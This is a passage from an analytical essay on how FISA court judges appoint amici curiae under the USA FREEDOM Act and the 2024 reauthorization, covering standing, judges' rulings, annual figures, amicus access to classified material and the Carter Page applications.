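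Time was also a problem. A judge on duty might handle 40 or more applications in a week. Eight of the eleven judges lived outside the Washington area and had trouble working on classified cases from home. The government would have to submit its drafts earlier so that the advocate could read and answer them, and the facts often changed in the meantime. If the advocate and the government disagreed about who could see a document, the judge would have to settle that too.

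Bates worried most about the effect on the government's honesty. When only one side appears before a judge, its lawyers have a heightened duty of candour, which requires them to disclose facts that hurt their case. Suppose an informant tells the FBI that the suspected agent in Chicago visits a foreign consulate only to renew his mother's passport. The government's lawyers should tell the judge, because nobody else will. Bates wrote that the government generally met this duty and routinely disclosed damaging information. He feared that agencies would become less forthcoming if the same information also went to "a permanent bureaucratic adversary", leaving the judge less informed than before. Agencies might even give up valuable surveillance to avoid exposing a sensitive source or method.

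As early as 1978, Attorney General Griffin Bell told Congress that the government would be less willing to share sensitive information in an adversarial hearing, as Chin recounts.

By August 2014 the House had passed a version of the USA FREEDOM Act with a panel of amici, while Senator Patrick Leahy's bill kept a special advocate. Leahy's advocate was weaker than the one in the original House bill, because the court would designate one in cases with new or significant legal questions and could decline to do so. Bates (2014) still objected, because the advocate would have broad access to the papers and a statutory duty to argue for privacy. He also thought the bill defined a new legal question so loosely that almost any application with new facts could qualify. And once an advocate joined a case, the court's staff could no longer ethically question the government's lawyers in private, which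 was how they resolved many problems.

Bates wrote that the House's amici would not cause "the same difficulties", but this distinction is only partly convincing. An amicus who reads the informant's story about the passport is also an outsider, and may well use it against the government. The judge could, however, decide not to show the amicus the story, so the House design protected candour partly by letting the judge keep the adversary less informed.

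Vladeck replied that Bates had exaggerated the advocate's role. Most bills focused on cases that set precedents for future surveillance, and many would have brought the advocate in only after the court had given its initial approval. Congress had also accepted some adversarial hearings already by allowing companies to contest orders through cleared lawyers. Prosecutors in ordinary criminal cases have to choose between disclosing evidence and not using it. Vladeck thought the government should face the same choice here, particularly since it would disclose the evidence only to a cleared lawyer and not to a defendant.

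The last point holds for evidence the government wants to rely on, but not for the informant's story, which the government would be happy to leave out. Criminal courts address that problem with a separate rule requiring prosecutors to give the defence important evidence in its favour. Some prosecutors break that rule, but this doesn't show that trials would be more accurate without defence lawyers. Congress could likewise keep the duty of candour in force when an advocate appears. Clearances would help with the fear of leaks, though an agency that wanted to win would still have a reason to withhold information.

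Nobody had good evidence about how agencies would behave. In *Who Speaks for the Bench about Surveillance?*, Gertner (2014), a retired federal judge, questioned Bates's claim to speak for the judiciary and argued that the Justice Department's support for Leahy's bill undercut Bates's prediction. The blog emptywheel disputed the second argument in *James Clapper, Bates-Stamp, and Gutting the FISA Advocate*. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, had insisted on keeping private communications with the court, and emptywheel took this as a sign that he planned to restrict what the advocate could see. If so, the executive branch could publicly support an advocate without accepting the kind that worried Bates.

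### Who could appeal

Giving an advocate the power to appeal raised a separate constitutional problem. Under Article III, a person who asks a federal court for relief must have standing. This means they must have a concrete injury of their own that the other side caused and the court can remedy, and an advocate for everyone's privacy has no such injury.

The Supreme Court had just applied this rule strictly. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, decided in June 2013, it held that the sponsors of California's ban on same-sex marriage could not appeal a ruling against the ban after state officials declined to. California law allowed the sponsors to argue for the measure, but that did not make them agents of the state.

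The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* (2014) examined several ways around the problem. Courts sometimes let a "next friend" sue for a person who cannot appear, such as a prisoner cut off from the outside world, but they usually expect the friend to have a significant relationship with that person. The advocate would have no such relationship with millions of unidentified telephone users. An agent can sue for someone else only with that person's authority, and people who don't know about the surveillance cannot authorize anyone to challenge it.

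An advocate independent of the government has trouble finding a client. Congress could instead make the advocate a government official, since officials often sue on behalf of the public. Then one part of the government would be suing another, and federal courts are generally reluctant to decide such cases. Courts have made exceptions, most famously when the Watergate special prosecutor demanded President Nixon's tapes, but the Supreme Court has never set out a general test.

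In Just Security's *The Constitutionality of a FISA “Special Advocate”* (2013), Marty Lederman and Vladeck had already accepted that an appeal by the advocate was a serious difficulty, but they argued that it did not affect the advocate's right to appear in the FISA court. They reasoned that the government starts the case, so the advocate is only another lawyer in it and does not need standing. They also found it strange to use Article III against the proposal, because the usual constitutional complaint about the FISA court is that it hears too little from the other side.

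They suggested three workarounds for appeals. Congress could appoint the advocate to represent the people whose records the government wanted, much as a court appoints a guardian to protect a child's interests in a lawsuit. It could bar the government from acting on certain major rulings until the Court of Review had confirmed them. Or it could encourage companies to appeal, with the advocate doing most of the legal work.

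The Congressional Research Service doubted the comparison with a guardian, because a guardian has long-established legal duties to a particular person and can be sued for breaking them, and none of the bills created anything similar. But Covington & Burling, a law firm that the internet company AOL had asked to study the question, found no insurmountable constitutional obstacle to a strong advocate, according to Fram's *A Public Advocate for Privacy*.

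Standing was a good reason to be careful about appeals, but it did not require Congress to let judges decide whether an outsider appeared. In *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts*, a companion report on the court's procedures, Nolan and Thompson (2014) thought Congress might well have the power to make the court hear from an amicus, though a mandatory rule could raise questions about the court's independence.

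### Does an assigned opponent improve judgement?

Both sides in Washington relied on assumptions about how judges think. Psychologists had run some relevant experiments, but none involved a secret court.

The best known is *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), by John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind. They tested a claim by Lon Fuller, the philosopher who invented King Rex, that hearing two opposing advocates keeps a judge from deciding too early. Participants judged a case in which a man charged with assault claimed self-defence. Beforehand, the researchers gave some of them other cases designed to make them expect guilt. The participants then heard evidence from either a single presenter or two opponents. The expectation of guilt influenced judgements less when two opponents presented the evidence.

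This resembles the position of a FISA judge who has approved many similar applications and expects the next one to be sound. But the researchers supplied the evidence, including evidence for the defence, whereas an advocate in the FISA court would normally have only the government's file. The participants were also not experienced judges, and a short exercise cannot reproduce the pressure of deciding a terrorism case.

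In a related study, *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), the same researchers had law students play lawyers gathering facts. Those working for one side searched harder than neutral investigators when the early evidence went against their client. This uncovered more facts in the weaker side's favour, but could also make a lopsided case look closer than it was. The study supports using adversaries to find neglected facts, but Bates said a FISA advocate would be unable to do this.

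In two 2001 papers, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* and *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues studied whether an opponent has to be sincere. They compared people who held a minority view with people assigned to argue for one. Sincere dissent was better at getting others to think in new directions. A devil's advocate could instead prompt people to come up with more reasons for what they already believed. One of the experiments tried three kinds of devil's advocate, and none did as well as a real dissenter.

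These results raise a concern about Kerr's plan, because a government lawyer assigned to oppose a colleague's application is close to a pure devil's advocate. They may also be a reason to choose amici who have spent their careers on privacy over amici who will argue whatever the judge asks. However, the experiments measured how people thought, not whether they reached the right legal answer. Judges are also used to lawyers arguing for positions they may not hold, so they may discount such arguments less than an ordinary discussion group would.

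The comparison with sincere dissent also leaves out the FISA court's practice for most of its history, which was to have no opponent. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review, which pooled earlier experiments, found that groups using a devil's advocate generally did better than groups that just took an expert's recommendation. Overall, the research gives moderate support for appointing an advocate and weaker support for any particular type.

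### The compromise of 2015

Congress chose the panel. Section 401 of the USA FREEDOM Act, which became law in June 2015, gives the FISA court and the Court of Review two routes to appointing an amicus:

- The court "shall" appoint a member of the panel when it thinks an application presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it finds that an appointment is not appropriate.
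- The court "may" appoint an individual or organization in any other case, including to provide technical expertise. It may also let an outsider who asks to do so file a brief.

Under the first route, a judge "shall" appoint an amicus, but the judge decides whether the question is new or significant and can then decide that an amicus would not be appropriate. Chin calls this "only nominally mandatory". The second route largely restated a power the court already had, though it does address a sensible point in Bates's January comments, that a judge might need help with a difficult technology even when the law was clear.

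Leahy's loose definition of a new legal question also disappeared from the text. The House Judiciary Committee wrote in its report that the phrase covered settled law applied to new technologies or materially different circumstances, but not routine applications that depended on facts. Judges can consult a committee report, but it does not bind them as a statutory definition would.

The act does not require an amicus to oppose the government. An amicus may argue for privacy and civil liberties, provide technical information or help with any other relevant issue. An amicus has no right to search incoming applications for difficult cases, enter a case uninvited or appeal. The court controls which papers an amicus sees and whether panel members may consult one another. Congress later revisited the rules on access and consultation.

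Congress addressed Bates's main fear. The act preserves the court's private communications with the government and provides that the rules on amici do not limit any heightened duty the government has when it appears alone. Robert Litt, formerly the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, told Chin that this was meant to stop the government from withholding information on the grounds that an amicus might appear.

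With the standing panel, judges no longer had to find a lawyer and arrange a clearance while the government waited for its order. This mainly helps judges who already have doubts.

### The case for a stronger advocate

Chin argues that Congress should return to a permanent office. Chin interviewed six current or former amici, two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers, and found that amici had not substantially interfered with the timely collection of intelligence. Under Chin's proposal, an advocate would receive every formal application and could join a case without the judge's permission after certifying that it fell into a category Congress had listed. The categories would include new legal questions, new surveillance programmes and investigations that raised concerns about freedom of speech.

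Chin's plan would avoid one of Bates's practical objections, that judges would waste time deciding, and often explaining in writing, whether each case needed an advocate. But the government could presumably still dispute a certificate, so judges might have to decide some of these questions later.

Chin's argument about candour relies on the Justice Department inspector general's investigation of the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The investigation found serious errors and omissions in all four surveillance applications. The inspector general then reviewed 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and the other 25 averaged about 20 apparent errors or poorly supported facts each. Only the government had appeared before the judge in these cases, and its duty of candour had not ensured accuracy.

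That weakens Bates's claim that the existing arrangement worked well, but it does not show that an adversary would improve matters. Agencies that are careless when unchecked could still become more guarded under scrutiny. The amici's record does not settle this either, because they had appeared in only a few cases a year, at the judge's invitation, and agencies might react differently to an office that read every application.

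Many of the amici doubted they could do much about factual errors without seeing the FBI's underlying files. Chin therefore proposes that the advocate also audit a random sample of approved applications. This seems a better way to catch mistakes like those in the Page case than adding a legal argument before approval, and it would not delay any surveillance. Chin admits that nobody knows how many audits would be enough. Checking one application in a thousand would probably not change how FBI agents behaved, while checking one in two or three would overwhelm the office.

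The case for Chin's model is stronger on questions of law. An advocate would need only the application, the statute and the court's earlier opinions to notice that the NSA was receiving records meant for the FBI. Congress could give an advocate the right to read applications and enter important cases, but leave appeals to the companies or the Court of Review. That would greatly weaken the constitutional objection, and a judge who hadn't noticed a problem could still hear the other side.

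## Deciding when an adversary must be appointed

Under the 2015 compromise, the judge who hears an application also decides whether the law requires an amicus. That decision depends largely on how the judge reads two phrases, "novel or significant" and "not appropriate", in section 1803(i)(2) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

### The test in the statute

Suppose the government wants to tap the phone of a reporter at a foreign government's television station, and argues that the job alone makes the reporter an "agent of a foreign power". The judge has to notice that the application depends on a reading of the statute, not only on facts about the reporter. If that reading is new or important, the "shall" clause applies, and the judge must either appoint a panel member or find that an appointment is "not appropriate". Otherwise, the "may" clause lets the judge decide whether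 to appoint someone, including a person from outside the panel.

A question counts as novel or significant only if it is "in the opinion of the court". According to Patel and Koreh, a judge who decides against an appointment must issue a finding that it is not appropriate, but does not have to explain why. Panel members see only the cases a judge gives them, so they cannot object, and the government has little reason to complain about being heard alone.

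A judge who would rather not have an amicus can find that one is not appropriate, which leaves a record, or can avoid leaving a record by never forming the opinion that the question is novel or significant. Judges did both within two years of the act.

### Judge Saylor's obvious answer

Section 215 expired on June 1, 2015, because Congress did not renew it in time. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. When the government applied for business records on June 11, the court had to decide whether the act had restored Section 215 or a much narrower 1998 law, which did not cover phone company records, now applied.

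Judge Dennis Saylor of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled for the government without an amicus in *In re Applications of the Federal Bureau of Investigation for Orders* (2015). He accepted that the question was "undoubtedly" significant and probably novel, but reasoned that Congress could not have wanted judges to appoint an amicus to point out the obvious. He therefore concluded that an appointment was not appropriate if the answer was so clear that "no reasonable jurist would reach a different decision".

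He had strong grounds for his answer. Under the old law, the section would return on June 1, 2015 to its wording of October 2001, before the PATRIOT Act. The new act changed that date to December 15, 2019. If the section had already reverted permanently, Congress would have been scheduling a change that had already happened. Congress had also revived other lapsed laws by changing only an expiry date, including the independent counsel statute in 1994.

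Patel and Koreh object that Saylor confused "not appropriate" with "unnecessary", a criticism that Goitein and Vladeck had made within a week of the opinion. On their reading, Congress had already decided that a judge needs an amicus whenever a legal question is novel or significant. The exception was for cases in which an appointment was inappropriate for a reason other than lack of need.

The wording alone allows Saylor's reading. The next clause lets a judge appoint an amicus in any case where that seems "appropriate", and a judge applying that clause would naturally ask whether an amicus would be useful. But a judge who has heard only one side is poorly placed to know that no reasonable judge could disagree. FISA court judges had approved the phone records programme for years before the Second Circuit heard both sides and rejected it. Saylor conceded in a footnote that an amicus might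 refine the arguments even when the answer is clear, but he did not discuss whether an amicus might show that the answer was not clear.

Saylor also had a narrower reason available, because the act was two weeks old and the court had not yet chosen anyone for the panel. Judge James Boasberg relied on this a day later, in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re A U.S. Person* (2015). The FBI had used a device that records whom a person communicates with, but not what they say, under an emergency authorization that a court had to approve within seven days. The government filed its final application less than eight hours before the deadline. Boasberg thought it raised a novel question about the act, but there was no panel, and missing the deadline would have barred the government from using what it had collected. The FBI had also stopped using the device, so the answer would have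 had little practical effect.

Boasberg's opinion helps the critics, because it gives the words "not appropriate" a purpose even if they don't cover easy questions. In another case that June, Judge Michael Mosman showed that a judge could also make an appointment without a panel. The government had asked to restart the bulk collection of phone records. Kenneth Cuccinelli, a former attorney general of Virginia, and FreedomWorks, a conservative advocacy group, knew about the programme from the leaks and asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to let them take part. Mosman found that he could not use the "shall" clause without a panel, so he appointed them under the "may" clause. He wrote that Congress had shown "a clear preference for greater amicus curiae involvement", a passage quoted in emptywheel's *In Reauthorizing the Dragnet, FISC Makes a Mockery of the Amicus Provision*. The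 court used the "may" clause again in September, in its *Order Appointing an Amicus Curiae* (2015).

### Judge Hogan and the new phone records system

The panel existed by the end of 2015, and on December 31 Judge Thomas Hogan issued the court's first decision on the system that replaced bulk collection. Under that system, the government had to name a "specific selection term", such as a phone number, and persuade a judge that it had reasonable suspicion linking the term to a foreign terrorist group. It could then get the records of that number, the numbers in contact with it (the first "hop"), and the numbers in contact with those (the second).

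Hogan considered appointing an amicus on only one issue. The act required the government to destroy promptly any call records that contained no foreign intelligence, while an older provision let the government keep evidence of crimes. Hogan allowed the government to keep such evidence for six months at a time and thought the question too easy to need an amicus. Patel and Koreh point out that the statutory test is whether a question is novel or significant, not whether it is hard.

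They also identify two questions on which he apparently did not consider appointing anyone. One is what counts as a specific selection term. Privacy groups had warned that the act's general definition of the phrase might cover everyone who stayed at a Las Vegas hotel on a particular date. For call records, however, the term had to identify an individual, an account or a personal device, so Hogan may have had an ordinary phone number in front of him and little to interpret.

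The other question, about the hops, is a better example. Hogan held, as the court had before, that only the starting number had to meet the reasonable suspicion test. The NSA then used its own databases to help decide which numbers had been in "direct contact" with it, and phone companies handed over those numbers' records too. If each phone is in contact with about 75 others over five years, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had assumed, one approved number leads to as many as 5,625 at the second hop. An amicus could have asked what the NSA meant by contact and whether anyone outside the agency would check.

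### The Section 702 review of 2016–2017

For part of its Section 702 surveillance, the NSA scanned internet traffic as it crossed the main networks. This "upstream" collection picked up messages that only mentioned a target's email address or phone number, along with unrelated messages in the same bundle of data. Some of these messages were between Americans inside the United States. Judge Bates had found the NSA's handling of these bundles unlawful in 2011, and the rules that followed barred analysts from searching upstream data for a particular American.

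In 2016 the court learned that analysts had been systematically breaking this rule. Judge Rosemary Collyer rebuked the government for an institutional "lack of candor" and refused to approve its new certifications until it dealt with the problem, but she let the collection continue under the previous year's approval. In March 2017 the government offered to stop collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, and asked for permission to search upstream data for Americans after all. Collyer granted this on April 26, reasoning that the NSA would now acquire far fewer irrelevant messages about Americans, though she acknowledged that it would still pick up some purely domestic ones.

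According to Patel and Koreh, Collyer neither appointed an amicus nor found that an appointment was not appropriate. Figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts are consistent with this, showing no appointments and no such findings in 2017. Either Collyer did not think that lifting a ban tied to a constitutional ruling was novel or significant, or she did not address the point.

Lack of time is a weak explanation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017) records that the government made its first submission on September 26, 2016, seven months before the ruling. The final version arrived less than four weeks before the ruling, but that was still much longer than the hours Boasberg had.

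Collyer held up the certifications for months, and the government gave up a kind of collection that privacy groups had long opposed. But punishing past violations is different from testing a new proposal, and no one was assigned to argue before her that the ban should stay. The court appointed three amici for the 2018 certifications.

### A panel member with no cases

John Cline, a criminal defence lawyer who had worked on several prominent national security cases, joined the panel in November 2015. He resigned in December 2017 without receiving a case. In his resignation letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Former FISA court adviser*, he worried that staying might suggest that "I am participating in the courts' work, when in fact I am not". He believed that some of the other members had also received no cases, and the rest only a handful.

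A lawyer who had appeared before the FISA court told the Washington Examiner anonymously that the court had used amici too little, but that the Court of Review had appointed them in every case since the act. The difference makes sense because by the time a case reaches the Court of Review, someone has usually identified a difficult legal question in it.

Cline also said he might have challenged the evidence in the FBI's application to surveil Carter Page if someone had shown it to him. The "shall" clause probably would not have required a judge to appoint him, because the problem with that application was its facts. A judge could have appointed Cline under the "may" clause, but only a judge who already doubted the FBI's account would have thought to do so. As of 2021, Patel and Koreh knew of no case in which an amicus had taken part in an application to surveil a particular person.

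The panel may still have had some effect even when none of its members was working on a case. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the FISA court told the government three times in 2017 that it was considering appointing an amicus to address a novel or significant question. Each time, the government either dropped the proposed application or changed it so that the question no longer arose. emptywheel's *In 2017, the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018) treats this as the government trying to avoid an amicus. That is plausible, but the official account gives no motive, and the government may have decided that the disputed part wasn't worth the delay. Whatever the motive, a weak legal argument that the government abandons does no harm in that application, but the court never rules on it, so the government can try it again later.

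### The duty Congress added in 2024

In October 2017 Benjamin Wittes and Susan Hennessey, a former NSA lawyer, opposed a proposal to require an amicus in the yearly Section 702 review. emptywheel's *Ben Wittes and Susan Hennessey Endorse Judicial Lawbreaking* (2017) quotes their argument that the requirement "usurps judicial discretion" and would make a busy court justify each refusal of help it had not requested. emptywheel replied that the same judges hear both sides in all their ordinary cases. The workload objection was weak because the review normally happens once a year. Wittes and Hennessey were right that the proposal would reduce judicial discretion, but that was its purpose.

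Congress adopted a version of the idea in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 (the 2024 Act). Whenever the government submits Section 702 certifications or procedures, or amendments to them, the court must appoint at least one panel member if it has not already appointed an amicus. This requirement applies even if the judge sees nothing novel or significant in the submission. A judge in Collyer's position would now have to appoint someone or give a written reason that the statute recognizes for not doing so. The same requirement applied when the government sought a new certification for intelligence on the international drug trade. The court approved that certification on April 9, 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

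The judge can still decline to make an appointment by finding that it is not appropriate or that it is "likely to result in undue delay". Congress did not define "not appropriate" this time either, although Saylor's reading had been public for almost nine years. A judge who wanted to extend that reading to Section 702 could argue, as Judge Eagan did about relevance, that Congress knew of the reading and did not change the wording.

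The 2024 Act also requires the court, if it appoints an amicus, to rule within 60 days of the submission or of the appointment, "whichever is earlier". Since a judge will normally appoint an amicus only after the papers arrive, the 60 days will nearly always run from the submission. If the judge takes three weeks to choose someone, less than six weeks remain for the amicus to read the procedures, write a brief and get an answer from the government, and for the judge to decide. The judge can extend the deadline by finding that "extraordinary circumstances" require it and that the extra time is consistent with national security. The seven months Collyer took would have required such a finding.

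When an application targets an American for electronic surveillance, as the one against Page did, Congress now requires the presiding judge to assign at least one lawyer to write an analysis of the evidence and any weaknesses in the application. The U.S. Code makes no exception for cases that look easy. But this lawyer advises the judge, much as the court's staff already did, and has no duty to argue for the target.

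The new duty to appoint amici applies only to Section 702, which lapsed in June 2026. Unless Congress revives Section 702, amici will have no new certifications to examine, and the 2015 test will govern everything else.

### What the annual figures can and cannot measure

The courts' administrators have published a report on the FISA courts for every year since 2015. As the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains, each must give the number of amicus appointments, the names of the people appointed, and the number of findings that an appointment was not appropriate. Congressional committees also receive the text of those findings, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The figures for three of these years show how much the numbers vary:

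| Period | Applications received | Amicus appointments | "Not appropriate" findings | Applications dropped or changed after the court raised an amicus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 8 to December 31, 2015 | 1,010 | 4 | 5 | Not published |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 | 352, not counting Section 702 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The annual count of findings doesn't reliably show how often judges went without an amicus. In three of the five matters with findings in 2015, the judge appointed an amicus under the "may" clause instead, as emptywheel notes. The 2017 count was zero, even though Collyer made her Section 702 ruling that year without either an amicus or a finding.

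There are also more appointments than cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts each person separately, and counts the same person twice if both the FISA Court and the Court of Review appoint them. The seven appointments in 2024 went to five people. The three amici in the 2018 Section 702 case served again when it reached the Court of Review, so one dispute produced six appointments. Patel and Koreh counted 17 appointments in 13 cases over roughly the first five years.

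Measuring whether judges obey the "shall" clause would mean dividing the number of cases in which they appointed an amicus or made a finding by the number that raised a novel or significant question. Nobody publishes the second number. The total number of applications is no substitute, because most applications depend on facts about one target. Dividing appointments by applications gives about 0.4 per cent for 2015 and 2 per cent for 2024, but the increase could reflect the new Section 702 duty, the fall in applications, or several people working on one case.

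Published opinions are an incomplete guide. The government must review for release any decision that includes a significant interpretation of the law, and Patel and Koreh counted 45 decisions released between 2015 and the time they wrote. But the executive branch decides which decisions meet that standard, and it can keep some of them secret. A judge who approves an application without writing an opinion, as Judge Howard did in 2006, may leave nothing to release.

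The statute's wording makes the problem worse. Because a question qualifies only "in the opinion of the court", a judge who never forms that opinion has arguably complied. An outsider could say that Collyer should have seen a significant question, but not easily that she broke the rule. If judges had to record whether each application raised a new or important legal question, the administrators could publish how many did without revealing anything about the cases.

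Section 702 reviews avoid this difficulty because every submission qualifies under the 2024 Act. In a year without findings, each one should have had an amicus. The public could not at first check this for 2024 because the executive branch classified the number of certifications submitted, which it declassified in June 2025.

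## Choosing the adversary and settling what they may see

A judge who decides to appoint an amicus must pick one, choose the questions the amicus will address and decide which secret papers to hand over. Each choice affects how well the amicus can argue against the government. The judge makes most of these choices, but the executive branch can influence several.

### The panel

Under *Title 50*, the presiding judges who choose the panel can take suggestions from anyone, including members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. A panel member needs expertise in only one field, which can be privacy and civil liberties, intelligence collection, communications technology or any other in which the court might want legal or technical help. The judges could therefore fill the panel without choosing a privacy specialist.

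The statute does not specify who decides whether a member is eligible to see classified information, but under security rules that Chief Justice John Roberts issued in 2013, the FBI checks the backgrounds of the FISA court's staff. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae* (2020) applies the same rules to amici. The FBI therefore investigates lawyers who may later oppose its applications. If a question about someone's clearance comes up after the appointment, the court decides what to do and may consult the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence.

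The judges chose the first five members in November 2015. Three had worked at the Justice Department. Jonathan Cedarbaum had been acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, Amy Jeffress had advised Attorney General Eric Holder on national security, and Marc Zwillinger had worked on computer crime before representing Yahoo in its 2007 challenge. The other two were John Cline, the defence lawyer who later resigned without receiving a case, and Laura Donohue, a Georgetown law professor who had argued that bulk collection was unconstitutional. The statute did not mention paying them until 2018. The court may now pay them at whatever rate it thinks appropriate.

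### The weight of former government lawyers

The 2024 Act requires a judge who appoints an amicus under the new Section 702 duty to choose, "to the maximum extent practicable", someone who knows both civil liberties and intelligence collection. Goitein told senators in January 2026 that this tilts the choice heavily towards former officials, because few others know how intelligence collection works. Former officials may share the government's outlook, and the court already hears the government's views at length.

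The rule is narrower than this criticism suggests. It covers only the Section 702 reviews and calls for only one person with both kinds of expertise. A judge who appointed two amici could satisfy it with a former NSA lawyer and choose a career privacy advocate as the second. But a judge who appointed only one, which the statute also allows, would have trouble justifying the choice of an advocate who had never worked with surveillance systems.

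There are good reasons to include some former officials on the panel. A lawyer who has drafted FISA applications knows what an agency normally writes down, and is more likely to notice when something is missing. Former officials who are already cleared can also start sooner. The concern is a panel made up mostly of people who have spent their careers on the government's side and may hope to return to it. The statute doesn't prevent this, since it sets no quota for outsiders and no waiting period after government service.

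### What an amicus may read

The statute gives an appointed amicus access to precedents, applications, certifications, petitions and motions, "or such other materials that the court determines are relevant". It is unclear whether "that the court determines are relevant" applies only to the other materials, which would give an amicus a right to read the application and the court's earlier decisions, or to the whole list, which would let the judge withhold even those.

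Precedents are a particular problem because the FISA court keeps so many of them secret. Suppose Judge Howard had appointed an amicus in 2006 to examine the phone records programme. The amicus would have learned of the 2004 decision about internet metadata because the government relied on it. But an amicus cannot easily ask for a helpful decision that the government does not cite and the judge does not remember. Another panel member might know of one from an earlier case, but the two may consult about the case only if the court decides that consulting is relevant to the amicus's duties.

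Two further clauses protect the government's secrets. An amicus may see classified material only "to the extent consistent with the national security of the United States", and nothing in the section requires the government to give an amicus privileged information. The statute does not list the privileges covered. An obvious candidate is the confidential advice an agency's lawyers gave about whether a programme was legal, which an opponent would want to read.

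Because the court can still communicate with the government privately, an amicus may argue with less information than the judge has, without knowing what is missing. The Attorney General may brief panel members between cases on how the government interprets FISA, but does not have to.

Goitein believes amici get too little of the underlying material. Outsiders cannot check this because the lists of what amici receive are generally secret too.

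### The terms of one appointment

On December 11, 2020, the government sent the FISA court a draft submission. Three days later the court found that the case presented a novel or significant interpretation of the law and appointed Amy Jeffress. Its order directed her to address a short list of issues, all of which the government blacked out in the public version.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decided which materials were relevant to her work and listed them in two exhibits, also blacked out. The clerk was to give her the materials by December 18, or later if the Justice Department's security staff had not yet confirmed her clearances. The court said it believed her access was consistent with national security, but gave the government until December 17 to object in writing and explain why. The order did not specify what would happen if the government objected, though the request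 for an explanation suggests that the judge expected to make the final decision.

Jeffress had until January 27 to file her brief. The government could respond by February 10 and she could reply by February 24, and oral argument would follow in early March. The government had to supply copies of anything it cited that was neither public nor already in the exhibits. If Jeffress needed help, she could ask the court to appoint someone else with the right expertise and clearances.

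The amicus got a serious hearing, with two rounds of written argument and a chance to answer the government in person. But on the same timetable, a Section 702 review today would reach the 2024 Act's 60-day limit by February 12, before the amicus had replied. The judge would have to shorten the schedule or find that extraordinary circumstances justified an extension.

### When the judge frames the question

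Before 2024, judges could tell an amicus which issues to address, as the court did with Jeffress, but the statute did not confine amici to those issues. The 2024 Act requires that an amicus "be limited to addressing the specific issues identified by the court".

The phone records programme shows how this could leave objections unargued. Suppose Judge Howard had noticed only the obvious difficulty, whether the records of every call in the country could be "relevant" to an investigation, and had asked an amicus about that. The amicus could have argued that the records had to be relevant to a particular investigation, as the Second Circuit later held. But several other objections on the privacy board's list, such as the NSA's receipt of records meant for the FBI, would have been outside the question unless Judge Howard had thought of them too.

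Goitein also argues, more generally, that the limit defeats the purpose of having amici, who are most useful when they raise something the judge has missed. A defender could answer that a judge with a deadline needs a focused brief, and that amici in ordinary appeals usually have to keep to the issues the parties raise. But in those appeals two opposing parties have already chosen the issues, whereas the FISA court judge chooses them after reading the government's papers.

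The limit may be less strict in practice. The statute doesn't bar a judge from adding an issue, and an amicus who spotted a serious problem could presumably tell the judge, who would be unlikely to ignore the warning. But an amicus who wants to follow the rule closely has a reason to stay silent, and a judge who doesn't want to widen the case can cite the limit.

The 2024 Act also narrowed the statute's description of whose interests amici represent. They were originally to argue for "individual privacy and civil liberties". The new text adds "of United States persons", a term that mainly covers citizens and permanent residents. Section 702 surveillance targets foreigners abroad, so an amicus in the annual review no longer has an express instruction to argue for the people under surveillance. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that these people include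 foreigners who use American internet services.

American courts recognize few constitutional rights for foreigners overseas, so the wording may have deprived them of few winning arguments. It matters more for foreigners inside the United States. If the suspected agent in Chicago is a foreign student on a temporary visa, he is not a United States person, although the Fourth Amendment normally protects people living in the country. An amicus could still raise his interests, because it can supply legal arguments on "any other area relevant to the issue".

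### The Carter Page applications

An amicus who reads everything the judge has read can test the government's legal reasoning but may be unable to tell when the facts are wrong. The clearest illustration is a set of applications in which no amicus took part.

In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The court renewed it three times in 2017. The applications relied partly on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer working for a research firm that the Democratic Party and the Clinton campaign were paying. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions across the four applications, including seven in the first.

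The CIA had told the FBI that Page was its approved contact from 2008 to 2013 and had described to the agency some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The application left this out and presented his past Russian contacts as suspicious. It also omitted Page's statement to an FBI informant that he had never met Paul Manafort, the campaign chairman with whom he was supposedly conspiring, and Steele's warning that one of his sources tended to exaggerate. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account cast doubt on parts of Steele's reports. The later applications did not explain this to the court.

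Before the last renewal, FBI lawyer Kevin Clinesmith altered an email about Page's relationship with the CIA to say that Page was "not a source". Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that the case agents had deliberately misled the court, but he also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two of the four orders had lacked probable cause.

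An amicus who saw only the first application could have argued that the judge should trust Steele less, because the FBI had disclosed in a footnote that whoever hired the research firm was probably looking for material to discredit Trump's campaign. But even a skilled amicus would not have discovered Page's dealings with the CIA, which were recorded in files that an amicus would not normally receive.

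### The audit of other files

The FBI had a procedure meant to prevent such mistakes. Since 2001, it had required agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in an application. Horowitz wanted to know whether the Page case was unusual, so his staff compared 29 applications targeting Americans, from eight FBI field offices, with the supporting files.

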